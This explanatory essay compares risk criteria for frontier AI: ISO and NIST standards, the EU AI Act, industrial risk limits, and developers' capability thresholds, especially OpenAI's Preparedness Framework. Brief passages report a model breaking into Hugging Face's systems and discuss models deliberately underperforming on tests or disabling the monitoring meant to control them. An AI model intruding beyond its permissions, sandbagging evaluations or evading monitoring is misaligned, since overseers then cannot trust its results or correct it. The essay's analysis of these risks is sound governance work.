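# Risk criteria in AI safety: why standards require them and how AI developers justify their thresholds

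## What a risk criterion is

A risk criterion is a statement, made before an assessment begins, of how much risk is acceptable and how the assessors will judge it. Safety-critical industries have used risk criteria for decades. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, also face the question of how much risk to accept whenever they release a model, because somebody might use it to do serious harm. Most describe the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without further safeguards, but do not say how large a chance of harm they would accept.

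The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk criteria as "terms of reference against which the significance of risk is evaluated". The definition appears in ISO 31073, a vocabulary of risk terms that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted word for word as *Risk Management* (2022). DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and advises industry on risk, says more plainly in *Risk criteria* (2017) that the criteria help to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" DNV treats "acceptability criteria", "tolerability limits" and "target levels of safety" as near-synonyms. In some AI documents, "risk tolerance" means much the same thing.

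### Two definitions of risk

The word "risk" has two official meanings, and the choice between them affects whose losses count. ISO's general standard *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk, and the effect can be good or bad, so a company's risks include the chance of winning a new market as well as the chance of losing a lawsuit.

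ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is a guide for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk more narrowly, as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The definition does not include beneficial outcomes or refer to anyone's objectives.

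Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens. An analyst can give it as a number (1% a year), a range, or a word such as "unlikely". Severity is how bad the harm would be, in deaths, injuries, money or some other unit. Guide 51 breaks likelihood down further into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. This breakdown matters for AI because the risk from a model can change when the model does not. For example, the risk falls if the police become better at catching would-be attackers.

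Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the expected harm. A 1% yearly chance of 100 deaths and the certainty of one death a year both give one expected death a year. Many people would not regard the two as equal, and many regulators do not either. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators often set separate limits for the death of one person and for events that kill many people. Some draw the limit as a line on a chart, with the number of deaths on one axis and their frequency on the other.

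The two definitions differ most when a company and the public stand to lose different things. A company's own risks are financial, legal and reputational. If a model helps strangers commit fraud and no court holds the developer liable, the developer may lose very little, but that does not reduce the victims' losses. Under ISO 31000, organisations should consider their obligations and the views of stakeholders when they define their criteria, so a company cannot simply ignore those victims. But the criteria should still reflect "the organization's values, objectives and resources", whereas Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to the current values of society. The same model could therefore meet a company's criteria under ISO 31000 and still pose a risk that is not tolerable under Guide 51.

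Writers on frontier AI mostly use the Guide 51 sense. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes the order of steps from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for the content, because Guide 51's purpose is to protect people. Koessler and colleagues exclude business risk altogether, which seems right for a technology whose worst accidents would mainly harm people outside the company. In their account, a model's benefits still count when someone decides how much risk is worth accepting.

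### Where the criterion enters

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five steps.

1. Set the criteria. The organisation decides what the assessment covers, whom the system might affect, and how much risk it will accept.
2. Identify the risks. Analysts list what could go wrong: the sources of harm, the events that could follow and their consequences. For a language model, one entry might be a novice who asks for help with growing a dangerous virus.
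3. Analyse them. For each entry the analysts estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.
4. Evaluate. Somebody compares the estimate from the third step with the limit from the first.
5. Mitigate. If the risk is too high, the organisation reduces it and then analyses and evaluates again, until the risk falls within the limit. If it never does, the product stays off the market.

Evaluation, the fourth step, means comparing the risk with a limit, so it cannot take place until somebody has set one. The term often causes confusion because AI developers use it in a newer sense, for a test of a model. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, using exam-like questions, a red-team exercise in which people try to get dangerous help out of the model, or a trial with human users. In the five-step scheme, such tests belong to analysis, where they supply information about one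 source of risk, alongside incident reports, usage data and expert judgement.

Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. A criterion normally applies to residual risk, because that is the risk the public will face. In the ISO vocabulary, residual risk can include risk that nobody has identified.

Koessler and colleagues cite motivated reasoning as a reason to fix the limit early. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable, whatever the estimate. A written limit makes that harder, though the same incentive may then lead the company to underestimate the risk. CAUL's *Risk assessment process*, a chapter in an open textbook for university students, describes boards that refuse to define criteria because they fear being judged in hindsight for having been willing to accept a given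 level of harm to people.

ISO 31000 puts risk criteria at the start of the process but also calls them dynamic, and asks organisations to review and amend them as necessary. This is reasonable where knowledge changes quickly, as it does in AI, but it means that a company could follow the text and still loosen its limit after seeing an unfavourable result. Setting a criterion early gives little protection unless the company also records when and why it changed the criterion.

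### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk threshold is a criterion stated as a limit on likelihood and severity. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which a system may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals do economic damage worth X with its help. Besides setting X and Y, whoever writes the threshold must specify which scenarios, time period and territory it covers, and how directly the model has to cause the harm.

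These choices change the number. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, which were explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The stated limit more than tripled, but the total allowed risk hardly changed, because the three old limits added up to 90 in a million. The period also matters. Twelve months would suit a company's planning cycle but would leave out a group that needs several years to build a biological weapon.

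DNV also describes other forms of criteria, including grids that mark which combinations of frequency and consequence are acceptable, ceilings on the cost of a safety measure, and purely qualitative conditions such as compliance with a code. Many organisations set two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, risk below the lower limit is acceptable, and between them the organisation must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. These limits reflect the organisation's own judgement, which DNV says technical advice can guide but not determine.

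A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of model ability at which the developer says it must add safeguards or halt. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, documents that describe how they plan to manage severe risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Koessler and colleagues count capability thresholds as a separate type of risk criterion because these thresholds set conditions under which a company may go ahead. But ability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to do harm, how competent they are, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared.

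### What a test score leaves open

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after pre-release testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. This was cautious, but the test finding does not include an estimate of how much more likely an attack had become, so no one can use it to check whether the safeguards were sufficient or excessive. Ziosi and colleagues make the general point that capability assessment results cannot express risk on their own.

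In this invented example, a model does well on a test of laboratory knowledge. Analysts conclude from the score and a great deal of other information that releasing the model would raise the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people from 0.02% to 0.06%. Expected deaths would rise from 0.2 a year (0.0002 × 1,000) to 0.6 a year (0.0006 × 1,000).

One company has a limit of 0.1% a year for attacks of this size, so it accepts the estimated risk of 0.06%. Another company has a rule against more than doubling the risk, so it rejects the same model because the risk has tripled. The two companies agree on the test score and the estimate, and differ only in the criterion. Without a criterion, neither could have reached a decision from the score, however accurate the test was. Both also needed analysts to convert the laboratory quiz score into a yearly probability of attack before they could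 apply their criteria.

The rule against doubling concerns marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. In the example, the baseline is the world without the model, and the invented figures give a marginal risk of 0.04 percentage points, or 0.4 expected deaths a year.

| Invented case | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Added expected deaths a year | Limit of 0.1% a year | Rule against more than doubling |
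|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.4 | accepts | rejects |
| Same model with safeguards | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.1 | accepts | accepts |
| More dangerous world | 0.06% | 0.11% | 0.5 | rejects | accepts |

In the second case, the safeguards have cut the residual risk to 0.03%, and both companies would release the model. In the third, each company reverses its decision from the original example. The model adds more expected deaths than it did there, but the rule against doubling allows its release because the world was already more dangerous. Koessler and colleagues warn against relative measures for this reason, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They would state the increase in absolute terms. An absolute increase still has to be measured from a baseline, and developers choose different ones.

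The invented limit of 0.1% is loose by the standards of other industries. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found acceptable yearly likelihoods for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranging from one in a million down to one in a hundred billion, so the invented limit is a thousand times looser than the loosest of these. The comparison is rough, because industrial limits typically apply to a particular activity or kind of installation, whereas the example counts attacks by anybody, anywhere. Industrial limits would also be hard to apply in practice, because the baseline of 0.02% is already 200 times the loosest of them. A developer that applied even that limit to the total risk would have to reject every model, including a harmless one. If the developer applied it only to the added risk, it would still have to reject the model in the original example, which adds 400 times as much risk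 as the limit allows.

### Four positions

There are four main positions on how to set the limit. Under the standards position, an organisation should state the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm before it assesses anything, and go ahead only if its estimate falls within that limit. Developers would set limits on what a model can do, because they believe testers can measure abilities more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The comparative position is to limit the risk that a model adds to the risk from existing tools or rival models. Under the case-by-case position, a developer should argue for each model's safety as a whole in a structured, evidence-backed document called a safety case, and reviewers should judge whether the argument succeeds.

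## The standards position: state the acceptable risk before assessing it

Several standards, along with the EU's AI Act, require or advise organisations to keep the risk from AI systems at an acceptable level. Most also call for the organisation to define "acceptable" before assessing the risk, but none gives a figure. A developer that wants one has to look to older industries, where regulators have set limits for decades, or to researchers' proposals for AI.

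### What the standards require

In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), consists of recommendations, so a company that ignores them breaks no rule. The standard recommends that top management take charge of risk, partly so that the organisation establishes "the amount and type of risk that may or may not be taken" and develops its risk criteria from that decision.

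ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) sets requirements for the management system of any organisation that provides or uses AI. Under clause 6.1, the organisation must establish and maintain risk criteria that help it tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It must analyse how each risk could affect the organisation itself, individuals and societies, estimate the risk's realistic likelihood "where applicable", and compare the results with the criteria. Designated managers must then approve the plan for treating the risks and accept any risk that remains.

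ISO/IEC 23894, which European standards bodies published as *Information technology* (2024), gives further advice on AI. It follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds comments specific to AI, such as a note that historical information may be scarce. The governing body, such as a board of directors, sets the overall risk appetite and leaves managers to identify, assess and treat particular risks.

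The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "risk tolerance" in its AI Risk Management Framework. Under the framework, organisations should determine and document their tolerances, and show before deployment that a system's residual risk does not exceed them. They should also document any risks they will not or cannot measure. But the framework does not prescribe a tolerance, and Koessler and colleagues found little guidance in it on how to define or use one. A NIST table matches the framework's items to the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

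The same idea applies more strictly to makers of medical devices. ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), which contains the standard ISO 14971, requires manufacturers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk and excludes business risk. Manufacturers must state in their plan for each device how they will judge its overall residual risk, and the criteria may differ from those for individual risks. ISO sets no acceptable levels because acceptability depends on the device and its intended use. For example, some risks that are acceptable in a pacemaker would be unacceptable in a thermometer.

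The Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives an example of a criterion that a device maker might adopt: no device may carry a risk of catastrophic harm such as death, even if this keeps some products off the market. A rule based only on severity has the advantage that nobody needs to know the probability. *Medical devices* (2020), ISO's companion guide to ISO 14971, includes advice on risks whose probability nobody can estimate, a problem that frontier AI developers share. But a severity-only rule would be far too strict for those developers. Hardly anyone can rule out that a capable general-purpose model will some day contribute to a death, so the rule would block nearly all such models.

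ISO's reason for not setting a level of acceptable risk also suits medical devices better than frontier models. A device has an intended use, and its maker can weigh the risk against the benefit of that use. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer did not foresee. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the existing AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, mainly address systems built for one purpose.

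The AI Act applies the idea to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants. Article 9(5), as Koessler and colleagues quote it, requires that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system be "judged to be acceptable", but it sets no acceptable level. European bodies adopted ISO/IEC 23894 unchanged in February 2024. That standard gives organisations guidance on managing risks to their own objectives, so a provider could follow it closely and still not know how much residual risk to the public Article 9 allows. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act relies on other articles and a code of practice.

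Article 9 rightly covers both the risk from each hazard and the total. Because the US limit for rocket launches combines hazards, toxic release alone could make up nearly all of the permitted risk. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) calls this weakness of overall limits "risk subsidy". A system can reduce risk on balance and still behave unacceptably in particular conditions. An AI developer with one limit for all its risks could likewise offset a high risk of biological attack with low risks elsewhere.

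### How older industries state a limit

The Federal Aviation Administration published the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour in a 1988 advisory circular. In a fleet that flies three million hours a year, a failure with a probability exactly at the limit would bring down an aircraft about once in 330 years. Engineers can work with such a small number because they can test components separately and have records of many millions of flight-hours.

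Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two limits for a member of the public's risk of death. According to Koessler and colleagues, the risk is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a duty that goes back to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Typically the operator may stop adding safety measures only when the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The operator would probably still have to install a filter that cost £1.2 million and prevented £1 million worth of harm, because the cost only slightly exceeds the benefit. Critics have called the principle vague and blamed it for excessive caution and for holding back innovation.

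The British nuclear limits restrict the risk to an individual. For accidents that kill many people at once, regulators often use a line on a chart called a frequency-fatality curve. The Dutch nuclear regulator's formula allows a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/N² for an accident with 10 × N deaths. The limit is therefore 10⁻⁵ per year for 10 deaths, 10⁻⁷ for 100 deaths and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000 deaths.

| Deaths in one accident | Permitted probability a year | Permitted expected deaths a year |
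|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

The number in the last column falls tenfold at each step because the regulator regards one large accident as worse than many small ones that kill the same number of people in total. A regulator that cared only about expected deaths would keep the number constant. AI developers who worry mainly about catastrophes would presumably want a curve that slopes at least as steeply.

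Regulators disagree widely about where such a curve should lie. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the UK Health and Safety Commission deemed a yearly likelihood of one in 10,000 unacceptable in the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment set the limit at one in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels, which makes the British limit 100,000 times higher. The two limits cover different activities, but a gap that large also reflects different judgements about how much risk people should have to accept.

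Koessler and colleagues studied how regulators had chosen their risk limits. Some started from risks that people already accept. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considered everyday activities such as driving when it wrote about nuclear power stations in 1992, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared nuclear power with coal in 1983. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many of them set the limit for an individual's risk of death at one in a million a year. Few weighed costs and benefits systematically. The main exception is shipping, whose regulators took aviation as their model because it had good statistics and an excellent safety record. They used airline revenues to estimate how much benefit society receives for each death it risks, and applied the same ratio to ships.

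None of these methods transfers easily to frontier AI. Driving is a poor comparison for an attack that a chatbot helped to plan, because the victims of the attack did not choose the risk. Copying a limit from another industry makes sense only if the benefits are comparable. Koessler and colleagues think that a full cost-benefit analysis may therefore be necessary for AI, though they point out that measuring benefits by company revenue would leave out some, such as fundamental scientific advances. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, because it doesn't deal well with harms that nobody can quantify. One alternative they list is robust decision-making, in which analysts test each option against many possible futures and prefer one that does tolerably well in most of them. Climate planners use it widely, but it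 remains largely untested for frontier AI.

A regulator also has to decide how to treat its own uncertainty, whichever method it uses. Koessler and colleagues recommend a stricter limit, as a margin of safety, where the harm would be large and irreversible. But a stricter limit will stop more models that would have done no harm.

### Military practice: a named authority accepts the risk

Armed forces deal with residual risk differently. A missile that shoots down an incoming drone may drop debris on the town it protects, even when it works perfectly, so engineering cannot remove all the risk. Under the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, which Braun and colleagues compare with civilian standards, engineers identify the hazards and reduce the risks, and the authority that buys the system is responsible for accepting the remaining risk. Britain's equivalent, Defence Standard 00-56, relies on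 the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

The US procedure makes clear who is responsible for accepting the risk and lets that authority accept more in wartime than in peacetime. But an authority that needs the weapon urgently may accept almost any risk. Braun and colleagues also observe that the people in danger may not be the ones who decide, which is equally true of frontier AI.

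ISO/IEC 42001 combines the two approaches. It requires risk criteria to be set in advance and a manager to approve the residual risk. That manager works for the organisation that wants to sell or use the AI system, whereas a military buyer at least belongs to a different organisation from the manufacturer.

### The case for risk thresholds in AI

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI make the fullest argument for applying the standards position to frontier AI. They favour risk thresholds mainly because these refer directly to the harm the public cares about. A developer that limits capabilities may restrict a harmless ability and overlook a dangerous one. A limit on deaths or economic damage avoids that mistake, provided someone can estimate them.

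A common unit of harm would also help developers divide their safety budgets sensibly. A company that counts expected deaths from both cyberattacks and biological weapons can spend where it would save the most lives. If it sets a separate capability limit for each field, it may unknowingly tolerate ten times as much risk in one as in the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would bring this benefit without any threshold. A threshold adds a commitment to act on the estimate.

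They also argue that a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting a risk. Their last argument is that safety techniques for AI change quickly, so a law that prescribes particular safeguards may soon be out of date. A regulator that prescribes only the permitted level of risk leaves companies free to find cheaper or more effective safeguards, but it has to check every company's estimates case by case and may have to make its own.

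All of this requires usable risk estimates, and Koessler and colleagues regard the lack of them as the main argument against risk thresholds. There have been few incidents to learn from, so analysts have to rely on risk models and expert judgement. The risk from rare events with enormous consequences is hard to estimate in any field. In AI, the necessary information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about would-be attackers and society's vulnerabilities. Researchers have since attempted estimates for bioterrorism and cyberattacks.

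Koessler and colleagues argue that a regulator can specify which effects count towards a threshold, just as courts do not hold people liable for everything they help to cause. They partly accept the objection, raised by some critics, that a general-purpose model resembles electricity in having countless uses and consequences, which its developer can neither foresee nor reasonably answer for. They would therefore concentrate on single events that cause large-scale harm, especially where no other company stands between the developer and the user. This answers the objection for a biological attack but leaves out slower harms, such as widespread job losses, which would need another kind of criterion.

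To counter the temptation to estimate low, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could verify the numbers, require outside assessors, or make a company divide each estimate among several people. For a biological attack, one assessor would judge how much a model helps with the idea, and others would judge acquisition, magnification (producing more of the agent), formulation and release. No single assessor could then easily control the overall estimate. But dividing the work offers little protection if all the assessors estimate low. If the probability for each of the five stages is a fifth too low, their product will be only about a third of what it should be (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The assessors' independence from the company therefore matters more than their number.

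Choosing a limit is still morally difficult because it involves putting a value on human lives, future generations and the environment. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model. That seems correct and is a good reason to make the choices explicit, but it does not make any particular number easier to defend.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

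Because risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues propose that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, not to replace them. The developer first defines a risk threshold, then builds a risk model of how a capability could lead to harm, and finally works out which level of capability would push the risk above the threshold.

Suppose a developer decides that an AI model may add at most 0.02 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The developer estimates that two groups attempt such an attack each year and that each has a 0.01% chance of success without AI, for a total of about 0.02%. The highest acceptable total with the model available is therefore about 0.04%, or 0.02% per group. The developer should set its capability threshold at the point where the model's help would double a group's chance of success.

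The table shows what happens to the capability threshold when other parts of the risk model change and the risk threshold stays the same.

| Invented situation | Chance without the model | Highest permitted total | Highest permitted chance for a group with access | Permitted increase in that group's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, both with access | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 2 times |
| Two groups, safeguards keep one out | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.03% | 3 times |
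| Four groups, all with access | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.015% | 1.5 times |

The developer can release a more capable model if safeguards keep out one of the two groups. If the number of groups doubles, the developer has to tighten its capability threshold, even if its model and its view of acceptable risk stay the same. A capability threshold set this way needs regular revision and requires information about attackers that the developer probably does not have.

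In practice, the second and third steps are much harder than in the example. A complete risk model would include every path to harm. Koessler and colleagues consider this extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology, so they suggest starting with a few important scenarios. Any scenario the developer leaves out makes the capability threshold too loose, because the missing harm does not count towards the limit. For the third step, Koessler and colleagues recommend using data on near misses and small-scale harm, extrapolating trends, and running a sensitivity analysis to show how much the result depends on each assumption. The developer must also find a test that can detect when a model would double a group's chance of success.

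The procedure has a precedent in the US nuclear industry, where the regulator uses its safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general safety requirements. Other industries more often compare each project's risk directly with a limit. In 2024, AI developers seemed to focus mainly on whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, and much less on how likely that was. Koessler and colleagues warned that year that this could make capability thresholds too restrictive, because other factors may prevent the harm. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that capability thresholds still mostly captured the possibility of harm rather than its likelihood.

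Koessler and colleagues add that, until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. For example, an estimate above the limit could require the company to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. It could also trigger further tests by outsiders. The company would weigh the estimate together with test results, expert judgement and commercial considerations, such as whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. It could even keep a capability threshold that appeared to allow too much risk, if the capability brought large benefits or the company had good reason to distrust the estimate.

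The qualification is sensible, because a strict rule based on an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 100 would stop harmless models and let dangerous ones through. But it weakens two of the paper's arguments for thresholds, which are that thresholds make companies act on their estimates and prevent rationalization after the fact. If a company is allowed to overrule an estimate because of a model's benefits or doubts about the method, it can still rationalize its decision. Compulsory notification would preserve some of the thresholds' effect if the recipient is independent of the company and has the power to stop the release.

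### What an auditor can check

The management standards let each organisation set its own level of acceptable risk, so a developer can conform to them with a very lax or very vague criterion. Suppose three developers want to meet ISO/IEC 42001. The first accepts a one-in-a-million chance each year that its models will contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people. The second accepts a one-in-ten chance. The third promises to avoid "unreasonable risk" and lets its managers decide what that means.

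An auditor has some grounds for objecting to the third developer's criterion. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable" results when repeated. The criterion fails that test if two teams start from the same estimate but disagree about whether the risk is unreasonable. The second developer's criterion passes because anyone who compares the same estimate with one in ten will get the same answer. It also separates acceptable from non-acceptable risks, as the standard requires, although it classifies almost every risk as acceptable.

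A developer could even use a recognised method to arrive at a lax criterion. Ziosi and colleagues mention "risk bearing capacity", a technique from an international standard on risk assessment for determining how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. By this measure, a company that is unlikely to have to compensate the victims of an attack can bear a great deal of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 still requires the company to assess the consequences for individuals and societies, but does not specify how much weight to give them.

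Even so, the records that ISO/IEC 42001 requires should show the auditor how the company assesses risks, what it has done about them, and how it justifies omitting any safeguard on the standard's reference list. The auditor can also ask for proof that somebody compared the assessment results with the criteria and that the designated managers accepted the residual risk. If the company has kept dated versions of its criteria, the auditor can see whether it loosened them after an unfavourable result.

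An auditor can confirm that the company followed its own method, but checking whether the estimates are right is much harder. Judging whether two groups a year or 20 are likely to attempt an attack would require specialist knowledge and perhaps secret intelligence. The clause on likelihood also includes the phrase "where applicable", so a company may argue that nobody can give a realistic likelihood for a catastrophe that has never happened, and then assess severity alone.

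Customers and the public learn even less than the auditor. Clause 6.1 requires the company to make information about its safeguards available to interested parties "as appropriate", but does not require it to publish its criteria. All three developers could therefore announce that they had set AI risk criteria in line with an international standard, and outsiders could not tell them apart.

One defence of the standard is that it applies to organisations of every size and type, and no single risk limit would suit both a hospital's scheduling software and a frontier model. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators solved this problem by setting the limit. Koessler and colleagues would prefer that regulators do the same for AI, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm falls on outsiders. With such a limit, an auditor could reject the one-in-ten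 criterion immediately, but would still have to find out whether the first developer's models stay below one in a million.

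## The developers' position: set limits on capabilities

In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, favours capability thresholds for now because developers can test what a model can do before they release it, whereas nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. It grants that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society. The Forum's members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all six had published safety frameworks with capability thresholds.

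### Why developers test abilities

The Forum presents capability thresholds as a compromise between risk thresholds and compute thresholds, which are limits on the computing power used to train a model. A compute threshold is easy to apply, and models trained with more computing power have so far tended to be more capable. But better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, and a very large model may have only harmless abilities. The Forum would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer study.

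Risk thresholds have the opposite problem, because they concern the right quantity but nobody can measure it well. Developers lack the failure records that aviation has, and the Forum expects that AI may fail in ways nobody has seen before. Its second paper, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), adds that safety rules in aviation mainly address accidents, while AI frameworks focus more on deliberate misuse. Misuse is even harder to predict because attackers can look for ways around safeguards. The frequency of past attacks may therefore be a poor guide to the future.

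A developer can study a model's abilities without any of this information. The Forum gives the example of a system that provides clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Biologists can check whether a model does this without knowing how many people would want the instructions.

Capability thresholds also let a company write down in advance what it will do if a model acquires a dangerous ability that no model has today. According to the Forum's technical report, this "if-then" structure keeps companies from spending on safeguards too early or delaying them once the ability is close. Early planning matters because some safeguards take a long time to build.

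Together these points make a good case for capability thresholds as a temporary measure. A developer that uses one will make the same decision whether the yearly chance of an attack is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. This helps when nobody knows which figure is right, but it is also a serious weakness, because the first risk is 100 times the second. The Forum itself expects risk thresholds to be a more direct basis for decisions if risk can be estimated reliably in the future.

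Developers still have to make some judgements about probability. Suppose a company restricts models that help novices build a weapon but not models that give experts a little extra help. It must believe that helping novices adds more to the risk, which it cannot confirm by testing the model. Its reason may be that there are more novices, or that experts can already manage without AI.

### What OpenAI counts as a severe risk

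OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets out its thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August 2026 it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, and one had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The April 2025 version still appears to be in force. OpenAI applied its thresholds on 1 September 2026 in *Path to Astra*, a post about its Astra model, and none of the nine posts on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November is a revised framework.

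OpenAI calls a harm "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says it chose a high cutoff so that the most severe risks would receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. This definition specifies the severity part of a risk threshold, but OpenAI does not state the highest probability of such harm that it would accept.

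The economic figure is also unusually high. The Forum's technical report describes large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars. It notes that Britain's National Risk Register classifies an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. OpenAI's casualty figure is similar to the British one, but its economic figure is about ten times as high, and OpenAI does not explain the difference.

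OpenAI closely tracks a capability if the resulting risk passes five tests.

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible scenario reaches the level of severe harm.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost or with those people, using existing tools such as those of 2021.
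5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it once the outcome had occurred.

Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement pass all five. OpenAI puts some other dangers into "research categories", where it studies the risk further before setting High and Critical levels. Nuclear and radiological weapons are in this group partly because the necessary materials and equipment are hard to get, and partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the danger by itself.

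The requirement that a danger be measurable follows from the developers' position, since a threshold that nobody can test for would be useless. But a danger can be hard to measure and still be large. OpenAI reduces this problem by attaching some duties to the research categories. For example, if a model may be deliberately underperforming in tests, the company says it will find a way to overcome this or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

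The fifth test leaves out harms that build up slowly and that society could still correct. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the criteria, and now deals with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. This division seems reasonable, but it means a model could meet every threshold in the framework and still cause a lot of harm.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels for each tracked category: High, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, which could introduce unprecedented ones. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The company dropped its "low" and "medium" levels because it had not used them in its decisions.

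| Threshold | What the model can do | Harm that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | More likely and more frequent attacks by terrorists |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention | Millions of deaths, with few defences available |
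| Cybersecurity, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Many more attacks of existing kinds, which may upset the balance between attackers and defenders |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | A catastrophe caused by one actor, for example through military or industrial systems |
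| AI self-improvement, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | AI research may begin to accelerate itself |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research, or make progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | New risks appear faster than people can detect and control them |

OpenAI's reasoning is clearest for biology. At the High level, the actor is a novice, whom OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the harm is an attack with a known biological agent. Its tests follow the same five stages as Koessler and colleagues' example, from the idea for an attack to the release of the agent.

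OpenAI does not say how much help counts as "meaningful", so it is unclear whether raising a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% would qualify. OpenAI also expects "significantly increased" likelihood and frequency of attacks above the threshold, but it does not estimate the increase or say how large an increase it would accept below the threshold. It also does not explain how a known agent would cause thousands of casualties. Some agents could, but others would be more likely to kill a handful of people.

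For cybersecurity, OpenAI explains even less. It argues that a model at the High level would remove bottlenecks that limit malicious activity, and so increase the number of attacks. It does not explain how more attacks would cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That explanation would have to cover which criminals gain most, which targets they choose, and how quickly defenders, who can use the same models, repair their systems.

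Another reason for OpenAI's High cyber level is that a model able to work independently for long periods and bypass technical restrictions might also disable the monitoring that the company relies on to control every other risk. This could happen without any criminal involvement, so OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use.

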